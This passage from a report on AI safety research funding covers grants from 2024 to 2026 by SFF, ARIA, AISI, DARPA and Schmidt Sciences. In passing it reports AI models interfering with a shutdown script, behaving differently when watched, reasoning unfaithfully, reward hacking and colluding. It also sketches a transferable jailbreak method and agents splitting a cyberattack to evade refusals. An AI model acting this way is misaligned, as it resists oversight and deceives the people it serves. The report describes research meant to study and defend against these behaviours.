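| Mixed or borderline technical research | 11 | $3.3 million | 10% |
| Policy, advocacy and public information | 32 | $17.2 million | 50% |
| Training and other field-building | 11 | $3.0 million | 9% |
| Other subjects, or unclear | 20 | $5.4 million | 16% |

Technical research therefore received between 16% and 26% of the money, and policy, advocacy and field-building received about 59%. Some of the classifications are debatable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was for years the best-known group working on alignment theory, but in 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, so it is in the policy row. Counting it as technical research would raise the lower figure from 16% to 21%. The mixed row includes SecureBio, whose biosecurity work extends well beyond AI, and Principles of Intelligence,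 which trains researchers and does research.

Palisade Research was the largest technical recipient, with $1.13 million. It tests whether AI systems will do alarming things, and in 2025 it reported that some OpenAI models interfered with a script meant to shut them down. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Timaeus ($276,000) uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. ACS Research ($706,000), a group in Prague, studies how AI systems and people behave when many of them interact.

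About a third of the technical money, $1.8 million, went to theorists and very small groups. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who received $258,000 and $230,000, study whether different minds would form the same concepts. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory ($140,000) develops a mathematical theory of agents that learn. The AI Safety Fund's rule on deployed models excluded this kind of research, and Open Philanthropy spent little on it in 2024. The sums are small, but they are the best evidence that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's different method led to different choices.

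The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than six times as much money in 2025 as the AI Safety Fund awarded, but its total for technical research, narrowly defined, was about the same as the AI Safety Fund's $5.2 million. Its technical funding was also less certain, because about half of it, $2.7 million, consisted of matching pledges.

Tallinn's stated priorities help explain the emphasis on policy. Manifund lists several ways to restrict AI that he wants to support, including liability laws, speed limits, certificates for data centres, veto committees and off-switches. Most of these depend more on legislation than on technical research. Technical researchers can contribute more to the constructive work he also wants to support, such as safety specifications for AI systems, AI for healthcare and controls built into hardware.

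The Survival and Flourishing Fund also published how its recommenders would have allocated more money, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). METR would have received $1.21 million of an extra $15 million, more than any other recipient and over twice its original recommendation. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of AI development, had the largest original recommendation, $2.04 million, but would have received only $20,000 of the next $5 million, evidently because the recommenders thought it nearly had enough. Other donors could not learn from an ordinary list of recipients which of these two groups could still use a large gift.

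### A second funder in 2026

The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* named Tallinn as the only funder and estimated that the main round would distribute $14 million to $28 million. Dustin Moskovitz had joined him as a funder by the time the fund published its recommendations on 30 September 2026. By mid-October, after revisions, the total was $63.13 million across 115 grants to 114 organisations.

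Tallinn's contribution to the main round hardly changed, from $34.33 million in 2025 to $34.10 million in 2026. The round nearly doubled because Moskovitz supplied the other $29.03 million in 2026. Moskovitz is one of the two people behind Good Ventures, and the fund had been the main philanthropic alternative to Good Ventures.

The S-process relieves Moskovitz of some of the burden he had wanted other donors to share, since recommenders find and defend the projects. Donors still keep control, and each draws his own curves for the recommenders, so Moskovitz and Tallinn could favour different recommenders and, through them, different projects. How independent Moskovitz's $29 million was of his other giving depends on how he set those curves and what he changed at the end.

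The Freedom Track's recommenders directed the largest share of the money, $31.22 million, though the fund had budgeted only $2 million to $4 million for the track. The track sought projects on free speech, individual liberties and the right of territories to govern themselves. The Main Track accounted for $13.49 million, the synthetic mean recommender for $10.40 million and the Fairness Track for $8.02 million.

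Recommenders on every track can evaluate every application, so the Freedom Track's half of the money did not necessarily go to projects about freedom. In 2025 the track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million. The 2026 figure shows whom the funders trusted. If the track had three recommenders, as planned, those three of the twelve evaluators directed more than $10 million each on average, compared with about $2.2 million for each of the six people on the Main Track.

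Tallinn's giving through the fund in 2026 will probably exceed $34.10 million. The fund also planned three smaller rounds with his money, of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. These rounds were open to projects unrelated to AI. The fund had not published their results by 1 November.

He has also promised at least $5 million for a prize closer to technical safety. It would reward AI companies that start inspecting one another's laboratories, under independent supervision, for dangers such as a model escaping its test environment before release. The S-process has also spread beyond the fund. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* presents an adapted version that other donors can join.

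### The dispute over the 2026 round

The 2026 round went badly, according to the company that runs the S-process. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, wrote on 9 September, three weeks before the results came out, that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also acknowledged that the company had not processed some grants that evaluators had recommended.

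The company said it would refuse to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. Few donors would object to the first rule, but the second is much harder to apply because some legitimate safety research alarms people. Palisade's shutdown experiments, for example, drew attention because the results were disturbing. There is no sign that the company has used the rule against such research, but applicants would have trouble predicting which work the rule would exclude.

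Part of the confusion concerned a new Advisory Organizations Panel. The company invited nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely benefits and harms were in dispute. Each could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain. Manifund describes the panel as a response to the round's problems, but it probably also contributed to them, since the company says its earlier messages wrongly presented the panel as able to approve or veto grants. The company now says the panel's opinions are not binding and have no formal role in the S-process.

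The company has named four of the nine: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group. All but the Center for Human-Compatible AI were on the fund's 2025 list of recipients. The panel's members know the field well, but they also compete for the same money as the applicants they were judging. The S-process protects a project that one expert loves and others dislike, but a panel of this kind gives the people who dislike it another chance to object. In the worked example, Ana could not stop Ben from funding the theorist, but with nine organisations commenting on disputed grants, the theorist would be an obvious target for objections.

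In a further dispute after the announcement, the fund withdrew its recommendation on 3 October for John Wentworth, one of the theorists it had supported in 2025, because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A speculation grant had already gone out, but the funders would not pay the rest of the grant. The fund did not criticise his research. The fund's method had given unusual research a better chance of being chosen, but recipients still depended on the approval of very few people until the money reached them.

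## Government research programmes, 2024–2026

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding AI safety research in 2023, and other public bodies started their own programmes from 2024. The largest was Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million. The British government created ARIA to fund research that other public funders would find too risky. Safeguarded AI is due to run until late 2027, and its budget is about $75 million at 2024 exchange rates, or some $21 million a year. By comparison, Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024.

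ARIA puts each programme under a director who has unusual freedom to start and stop projects. The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. He wanted guarantees for AI like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft, a comparison ARIA used in its early description of the programme. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the work of other AI systems against mathematical proofs of safety.

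### How a proof can limit an AI system

A gatekeeper needs a world model, which mathematically describes the surroundings in which an AI system acts, and a specification, which defines acceptable behaviour in the same mathematical language. A verifier checks each proposed action against both.

Suppose an AI system orders a medicine for a hospital. According to the world model, patients need between 0 and 20 packs a day, an order arrives the next morning, and the store has room for 100 packs. The specification requires that the hospital never run out and that the store never overflow. One morning the store holds 30 packs, and the AI proposes to order only 5 more to save money. The verifier rejects the order because, if patients need 20 packs on both days, the hospital will start the second day with 15 packs and end it 5 short.

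An order of 10 packs would cover those two days, but the hospital also must not run out on the third day or any day after it. The AI can cover all of these days at once by supplying a proof certificate, an argument that is easy to check even if it was hard to find. Here the certificate is the claim that the store holds between 20 and 100 packs every morning. If the store holds *x* packs today and the AI orders *q*, it will hold between *x* − 20 + *q* and *x* + *q* tomorrow. The claim stays true if *q* is between 40 − *x* and 100 − *x*, and the AI can always find such an order. The verifier can establish that the hospital will never run out by checking this one step from each morning to the next. With 30 packs in the store, the verifier would accept any order from 10 to 70.

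Real demand has no firm upper limit, so a specification may instead cap the probability of harm. If the chance that patients need more than 20 packs is at most 1 in 10,000 on any day, the chance of at least one such day in a year is at most 365/10,000, or 3.65%. A certificate with this bound would not satisfy a specification that allows only a 1% risk, so the AI would have to find a better argument or keep more stock.

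These guarantees depend on the world model. In an epidemic, patients might need 35 packs a day, and the hospital would run out even though the proof contained no mistake. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people examine them. Another safeguard is a monitor that compares incoming observations with the world model. In the hospital, it would raise an alarm on the first day demand passed 20 packs.

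The hospital's certificate takes a few lines of algebra. Nobody could write one by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but an AI system might find one, and a small, trusted program could then check it. The most attractive feature of this approach is that the AI need not be trustworthy, because a false proof would fail the check. Alignment research is still needed, however. Ammann lists the reliability of future AI systems among the programme's open questions, because an unreliable system would give less help with the proofs.

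### Whom ARIA paid

ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theoretical work and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, according to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* listing. It funded 22 teams to define a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and certificates. Most of the teams are at British universities, including Edinburgh, Oxford and York, but others are in Pisa and Tallinn, and two consist of independent researchers. Many of the researchers work on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. The programme needs it because a model of a large system has to combine models of its parts, which may use different kinds of mathematics.

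Most of these mathematicians would probably not have applied to an AI safety charity. One exception is Vanessa Kosoy. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which she leads, received funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025.

ARIA also funded six teams from economics, law, philosophy and other fields to study how a society should choose its specifications. In the hospital example, a mathematician can prove that the risk of a shortage is below 1%, but someone else has to decide whether 1% is acceptable.

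A 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, suggested applications in energy systems, epidemiology, spaceflight and robotics. One team, led by the start-up HASH, chose pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

### Why ARIA changed the programme

ARIA planned to give the largest single award, £18 million or almost a third of the budget, to a non-profit that would develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. It paid for a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals and set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for the final competition (ARIA, 2025), but cancelled the competition shortly before that date.

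Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the programme needed. He told colleagues that he would probably not choose a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

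Dalrymple was in effect asking about additionality, the extent to which a grant pays for work that would otherwise have gone unfunded. If companies were going to build the same abilities anyway, £18 million of public money would have added little. Few public funders could have acted on that conclusion within days of a deadline. Cancelling the grant hurt the applicants, who had already prepared bids.

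In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of its applications work and turned towards cybersecurity. Existing projects could finish, and a few might receive extensions, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026 while he stayed on as an adviser, also gives a political reason. The hope in the first thesis was for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, but timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

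The programme now aims to use AI to write software with proofs that it is secure. ARIA has a precedent in HACMS, a project of the US military's research agency DARPA, in which verified software on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Kathleen Fisher, who later became ARIA's chief executive, ran HACMS. The work of proving grew too quickly with the size of the software, but AI may now be able to do most of it.

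ARIA's first call for cybersecurity teams closed on 1 July 2026, and it has since opened a rolling call. Teams will build software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break it. ARIA warns that it may fund nobody in a given review.

The change makes the programme more likely to produce something useful by 2027, but moves it away from technical AI safety research. A verified firewall protects a power station from an attacker who uses AI, but does little to make any AI behave as intended. The mathematical tools could still serve the original purpose, so part of the £59 million can reasonably be counted as safety research funding, but no longer all of it.

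### The AI Security Institute's small grants

The British government also gives research grants through its AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's first scheme was the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which the government announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Systemic risks arise when many people and institutions come to rely on AI, for example in hospitals, financial markets or energy grids. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports 20 awards of up to £200,000 for year-long projects on subjects such as misinformation, protecting infrastructure and how people interact with AI models. The £4 million total equals 20 awards at the maximum, so the amount awarded may be lower. Much of this research concerns society's use of AI and falls outside technical safety research.

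AISI's Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI safety and security, including better defences against attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Universities and non-profits outside Britain can apply. The timetable in AISI's *Grants* is quick for a public body. AISI shortlists within two to four weeks, gives applicants about two weeks to write a full proposal with help from one of its researchers, and decides within another four weeks. Proposals must show that the research would not happen without the grant.

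AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. Universities can easily wait for the money, but a small non-profit has to find the first month's salaries elsewhere and may need a philanthropic grant to cover them. AISI will consider one advance payment, but only in exceptional cases.

Both schemes are small beside AISI's later Alignment Project, a pooled fund to which ARIA and the Canadian government also contribute.

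### American programmes at the NSF and DARPA

In October 2023, the NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, under its $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The call for proposals excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better general performance. This rule is useful because almost any improvement to a model could count as safety research if making fewer mistakes were enough to qualify.

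Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the money, but the NSF chose the projects through its own academic review, so it could fund researchers whom Open Philanthropy's staff had never assessed. This was probably part of the appeal for Open Philanthropy, which was short of grantmakers.

The next American programme was AI Forge, which DARPA, the military's research agency, and the NSF launched on 1 June 2026 together with a centre for AI standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They were responding to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announcement says that companies neglect these subjects because they lack immediate commercial uses. This is more convincing for military networks than for interpretability, on which the leading AI companies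 have their own teams.

DARPA drew up 15 research challenges after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. Several of them would look familiar to a philanthropic funder:

- Researchers are to build sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. Since checking every action would make the agent too slow, a sandbox might hold back only high-stakes actions for approval and sample the rest afterwards.
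- Another challenge asks for tests that still predict an agent's behaviour when the agent has learned to recognise that someone is testing it.
- A third asks how to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, when investigators cannot see inside the model.

AI Forge also promises university researchers access to leading companies' computing power and models. If the companies provide deeper access than the AI Safety Fund allowed under its rule on deployed models, academics could run experiments that funding alone would not make possible.

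DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities, lists expected awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project for up to a year. The second funding cycle, with short proposals due by 6 November 2026, offered about $1.5 million over one year, according to Manifund. That is roughly three times the AI Safety Fund's average grant in 2025.

Nearly 130 universities responded to the June notice. Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the competition, and a governing council decides which teams may pitch their ideas in person. In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* page, on the platform that hosts the programme, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

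### Canada's research programme

Canada announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. In one of its two research streams, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, awards grants to academics. In the other, the National Research Council carries out projects on the government's priorities. CIFAR began with small "catalyst" projects and then added larger teams called solution networks, one of which works on ways for courts to deal with AI-generated evidence. As with Britain's systemic grants, some of this work is about AI's effects on institutions more than the behaviour of the models, so the C$50 million is an upper limit on what Canada has promised for technical safety research through the institute.

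### What public money can and cannot do

The sums in the table are not comparable enough to add up. Some are whole budgets and others the size of a single award.

| Programme | Money | Who can lead a project |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million, mid-2024 to 2027 | universities, companies, non-profits, individuals |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | about £4 million for 20 projects | researchers based in Britain |
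| Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 per project | universities and non-profits, including foreign ones |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million for 2023 and 2024 | mainly American universities |
| AI Forge | about $1.5 million per project | American universities |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | mainly Canadian researchers |

Philanthropists could afford most of these programmes but would have trouble running some. No foundation could bring together 15 defence and intelligence agencies to describe where AI fails them, or offer researchers a route into the systems those agencies use. AISI tells applicants that it may use their findings in its own tests of AI models and its policy advice. Governments are also well placed to bring in people from outside the field. ARIA's 22 theory teams came largely from established mathematics and computer science departments,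 while philanthropic money for AI safety has tended to go to specialist non-profits.

Public funders can also pay for slow, general work whose benefits nobody can keep for themselves. ARIA's tools will be free for anyone to use by default, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. Few private funders of AI safety had put tens of millions of pounds into the mathematics of a single approach, though a philanthropist could do so.

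AI Forge's eligibility rules exclude many of the people whom private funders support. The independent theorists and small non-profits that did well in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds cannot lead an AI Forge project. DARPA also expects to limit key staff to American citizens and permanent residents, which would keep many foreign researchers at American universities out of the main roles. Each university had to send a single response, approved by a senior administrator, and DARPA told those unwilling to share intellectual property with the other participants not to reply. ARIA had much looser rules and gave grants to independent researchers and foreign universities.

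Budget cycles are also a problem. The NSF promised money for only two years, less time than a doctoral student needs to finish a thesis. AI Forge's projects last at most a year, which suits a fast-moving subject but gives a university little reason to hire anyone permanently. Safeguarded AI has a fixed end, and Ammann lists as unresolved the question of who will maintain its tools after 2027.

Political priorities can change during a grant. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The American centre that works with DARPA was also once called an AI Safety Institute, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A new name is weak evidence of a new research agenda, and the British institute started its largest alignment programme after the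 change. The wording of AI Forge is more informative, because DARPA presents interpretability and control as ways to secure "American AI dominance". DARPA also plans to revise the programme's list of challenges every six months. Researchers who want to make AI systems controllable can get substantial funding from AI Forge for now, as long as the military shares that goal.

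## Schmidt Sciences' grants for AI safety science, 2025–2026

The private foundation Schmidt Sciences began paying academics for AI safety research more than a year before DARPA and the NSF launched AI Forge to fund similar work. Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024, and it also funds astrophysics, biosciences and climate research. In February 2025 it announced the first 27 projects of its new AI Safety Science programme (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The projects shared about $10 million, an average of some $370,000 each.

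The total was nearly twice what the AI Safety Fund awarded later that year, and about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy had committed to technical safety research in 2024. Eric Schmidt had already helped start the AI Safety Fund, and Schmidt Sciences joined AISI's Alignment Project in July 2025 (Schmidt Sciences, 2025).

### Why the money went to academics

AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but Schmidt Sciences, like DARPA, thinks they neglect work with no quick commercial return. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls such work a "global public good" and concludes that philanthropists should pay academics and non-profits to do it. The argument is strong for better testing methods, which a company can't easily charge for, but weaker for defences against hackers, which companies need to sell AI agents to businesses.

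University researchers also lacked the means to study leading models, so the programme offered computing power from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models through an API. The API lets a researcher's software send a model thousands of questions.

### The first 27 projects

The table groups the projects by their titles. Some would fit in more than one row.

| Scientific question | Projects | Examples |
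|---|---|---|
| Do safety tests measure what they seem to measure? | 8 | leaked test questions; tools for building benchmarks |
| How do single AI agents fail? | 7 | cyberattacks; reliability; behaviour over long periods |
| Can training, guardrails or proofs prevent harm? | 6 | removing harmful abilities; verifying software |
| What new dangers appear when agents interact? | 4 | loss of privacy; game theory |
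| Why do attacks on models work, and what stops them? | 2 | attacks that carry over between models; hidden instructions |

The AI Safety Fund mostly paid for new tests, but several of these projects examined whether tests can be trusted at all. Two concerned contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Suppose 40 of 100 questions have leaked, and the model gets all of those right but only half of the others. It scores 70%, though it would score 50% on questions it hadn't seen. The distortion is hard to measure because a model may also answer correctly after seeing a similar question, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as contamination or learning.

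Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, studied why an attack designed for one AI model often works on others. In 2023, he and colleagues had shown how to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. They used a computer search to find strings of characters that made models with public weights comply with harmful requests, then added the same strings to requests sent to the commercial products.

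This success is surprising because different companies had trained the models separately. Perhaps models trained on similar text learn similar internal features and so share weaknesses, or perhaps some of the models had learned from the output of others. If similar training data are enough to cause the problem, a company gains little protection by keeping its weights secret, since attackers can practise on someone else's model.

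Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign set out to measure how well AI agents carry out complex cyberattacks, according to Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. A real attack takes several steps, and an agent must succeed at all of them. An agent that succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time completes the whole attack only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), but one that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes it 77% of the time. A benchmark that tested the steps one by one would understate this improvement.

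Bo Li, also at Illinois, planned a virtual environment in which software automatically attacks AI systems to find their faults. Li also wanted to know how much access to a model each kind of evaluation needs. An outsider may only be able to send questions and read the answers, while a developer can inspect the model's internals or train it further. The AI Safety Fund had limited its first grantees to deployed models. Evidence that outsiders miss serious faults without deeper access would strengthen the case for requiring companies to provide it.

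Another project aimed for AI agents that work correctly 99.999% of the time, which engineers call "five nines" of reliability. Checking that an agent is this reliable is expensive. If its failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is no more than 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. At a dollar a trial, that would use up most of an average grant from the programme.

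One project used conformal methods, which turn a sample of past cases into a guarantee about the next one. Suppose a filter gives each of a model's answers a danger score, and the researchers have 99 answers that people have judged harmful. They set the filter to flag any answer that scores at or above the fifth-lowest of those 99 scores. If the next harmful answer comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has only a 5% chance of falling in the lowest five and going unflagged. This holds even if nobody understands how the model works. But the guarantee fails if attackers invent a new kind of harmful request, just as ARIA's proofs fail when the world model is wrong.

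### Reasoning models and the second call

In March 2025 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals on a single subject, inference-time compute, which is the computing a trained model uses when it answers a question. Developers had found that models gave much better answers if they used more of it to write out steps, check them and try other approaches before replying. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples of these reasoning models.

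The written steps, called a chain of thought, are useful for safety because a person or another program can read them and spot a bad plan before the model acts. This works only if the steps are faithful, meaning they reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the hint changes the model's answer to 40 questions but the chain of thought mentions it in only 10, the chain of thought was unfaithful in three quarters of those cases.

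Long reasoning can also create new risks. An attacker can try to plant instructions in the chain of thought, and a model trained to reason may find cleverer ways to earn a reward without doing the task. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) asked applicants to describe, in no more than 500 words, the most critical challenge or opportunity and how they would address it. Only those who passed this stage had to write a full proposal. Grants were up to $500,000 over 12 to 18 months.

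The foundation lists 20 projects on the subject, and at least five of them concern whether people can read or trust a model's reasoning. One measures faithfulness with computer code, where running a program shows what happened at each step. Another looks for Hawthorne effects, in which a model behaves differently because it thinks it is being watched. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would undermine most of the evaluations that funders had paid for since 2023.

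Atlas Wang's team at the University of Texas wants to remove sensitive knowledge from both a model's answers and its reasoning, according to UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. A model trained not to give a dangerous fact in its answer may still reveal it in its reasoning steps. Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when and why models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already prefers (Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026)).

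The 20 projects would have cost $10 million if each had received the maximum, but Caliskan's grant suggests that the total was lower. Manifund puts the foundation's AI safety giving in 2025 at $10 million across 27 grants, a count that evidently excludes these projects.

The offer of free access to OpenAI's models was of limited use for research on faithfulness. OpenAI showed users summaries of its models' reasoning but hid the full text, so researchers could not compare the two. Models with public weights, such as R1, were better subjects, though most people used other systems.

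### Larger calls in 2026

The programme, by then renamed Science of Trustworthy AI, offered much larger grants in 2026. Schmidt Sciences also opened a call for proposals on interpretability and ran a joint call with four other funders.

| Call | Closed | Money per project | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI, Tier 1 | 17 May | up to $1 million | 1–3 years |
| Trustworthy AI, Tier 2 | 17 May | $1 million to $5 million or more | 1–3 years |
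| Interpretability | 26 May | $300,000 to $1 million | 1–3 years |
| Multi-agent safety, Tier 1 | 8 August | up to $300,000 | 1–2 years |
| Multi-agent safety, Tier 2 | 8 August | $300,000 to $1 million | 1–2 years |

For the trustworthy AI call, Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in Tier 2 proposals that could change what the field believes is possible. A $5 million grant would be more than 13 times the average in the first cohort. Schmidt Sciences also preferred joint proposals from several laboratories, and in Tier 2 it gave priority to projects that were a main focus for the lead investigator. That condition was sensible because a professor who runs many projects may have little time for each.

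The accompanying research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, compares the development of leading AI models to alchemy. Developers add data and computing power and hope for good behaviour, but can't reliably predict what a model will do in new conditions. Schmidt Sciences seeks research on why models learn unintended goals, how training can change those goals as well as the model's words, and how to oversee systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. One oversight method is to have two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, on the theory that a flaw is easier to spot when someone points it out.

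A large part of the agenda concerns validity. An honesty test of factual questions has poor construct validity, because a model can score well by knowing many facts. It has poor predictive validity if models that pass it later mislead their users. Schmidt Sciences told applicants that a new benchmark without a credible argument for its validity would not be competitive. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had spent heavily on benchmarks in 2024.

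The interpretability call was narrower. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools to detect and correct deception, which it defined as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. The tools had to beat methods that do not look inside the model. For example, a tool that catches 80% of a model's lies by reading its internal signals would add nothing on that test if another AI caught 85% by reading the conversation. The foundation also asked for negative results showing where ordinary training consistently works better than steering a model through its internals. It called the programme a pilot and said real progress might lead to a much larger investment.

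Schmidt Sciences is also organising a competition between red teams and blue teams, according to its *AI Interpretability*. The blue teams must find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. This is much harder than the usual test, in which researchers look inside the model for signs of a lie they already know about. Manifund found no way for outside teams to apply.

### Five funders for multi-agent safety

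In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm) jointly offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) does not divide the sum by funder, so Schmidt Sciences' share is not publicly known. The full $10 million would pay for only ten projects at the maximum of $1 million each, or about 33 at $300,000.

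The funders worried about dangers that tests of a single model miss. For example, an agent might refuse to plan a cyberattack, but three agents with different owners might each complete a harmless-looking part of the attack. Agents that bargain with one another could learn to collude, or one agent's mistake could spread through a whole network. The call for proposals covered simulated markets and other test environments, the science of how groups of agents behave, secure ways for agents to identify themselves and make commitments, and methods of monitoring deployed agents.

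Applicants had to explain why commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem without help, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. This requirement tests whether the work would happen without a grant, which is useful when two of the funders belong to Google, which could pay for research it needs out of its own budget. Schmidt Sciences ran the process, so an applicant could reach all five funders with one proposal. The call was open worldwide, unlike AI Forge, but companies could not lead projects, and independent researchers had to find a non-profit to hold the money.

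### Missed dates and a departure

Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on its trustworthy AI and interpretability calls by summer 2026. By 1 November, more than five months after the first two deadlines, it had announced no awards from any of the three calls, according to Manifund. Decisions on the joint call were not yet late, since its funders had promised them for the autumn.

Schmidt Sciences may have told some applicants its decisions privately. Caliskan's university did not publicise a "2025" award until April 2026, so the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that a funder has made no decisions. Still, applicants needed to know the outcome to decide whether to hire a researcher or apply elsewhere, and without announcements other funders could not be sure which projects still needed money.

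The programme also lost its leader, Michael Belinsky, who left in July 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Belinsky had started the programme and directed Schmidt Sciences' AI institute, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of only two people there work on AI safety, so losing one while reviewing two calls probably contributed to the delay, though Schmidt Sciences has not given a reason. The programme's outside advisers, who included Ajeya Cotra, could not replace staff who read proposals and negotiate with universities.

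The foundation's other AI work continued. It named 28 researchers to its separate AI2050 fellowships for 2026, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. In September it introduced GlossoGen, an open-source platform for studying how groups of AI agents develop their own ways of communicating (Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026)). The platform came from a separate pilot programme and included no new grants. The delay therefore seems specific to the safety calls.

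### What a modest university grant can buy

The first cohort's main strength was its researchers. Besides Kolter, they included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book that criticizes exaggerated claims about AI. Donors who mainly fear an AI catastrophe would have been unlikely to fund Narayanan. His inclusion suggests that the foundation looked beyond the usual recipients of AI safety funding and did not require its researchers to agree about how dangerous AI is.

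It is less clear how much the grants changed these researchers' work. Kolter had published on attacks against AI models for years, Kang was already known for work on AI and cybersecurity, and both could probably have found other funding. The grants may have had more effect on doctoral students and junior researchers. Professors need funding to hire them, and those hired may then spend their careers on AI safety.

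By McAleese's rule of thumb, the average Schmidt grant would pay for one non-profit researcher on a $150,000 salary for about 15 months. Universities pay doctoral students far less. The foundation's later calls also capped overheads, the share a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 10% of the award, so at least $900,000 of a $1 million grant must go to the research itself. That figure would be only about $667,000 if the university added 50% to the direct costs, as many American universities do on federal grants. With the cap, the same grant funds about a third more research, but the university has to cover the rest of its overheads from other income.

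All 27 grants together would have covered a tenth of the cost of developing one leading model. Eric Schmidt wrote in 2024 that many models cost more than $100 million to develop, as Adams notes.

Most of the projects did not need to train such a model. Kolter's question can be studied on small models with public weights, and Kang's mainly requires access to finished ones. Money is a much greater obstacle for research on how training produces good or bad behaviour. One of the 27 projects looks for scaling laws, formulas that predict how well safety measures taken during training will work as models grow. Suppose that, with one such measure, a model with 100 million parameters gives harmful answers 20% of the time and a model ten times larger gives them 10% of the time. If the rate keeps halving with each tenfold increase in size, a model with 100 billion parameters would give harmful answers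 2.5% of the time. An academic can afford to train the two small models, but probably only a company or a government can afford to train the large one and test the prediction.

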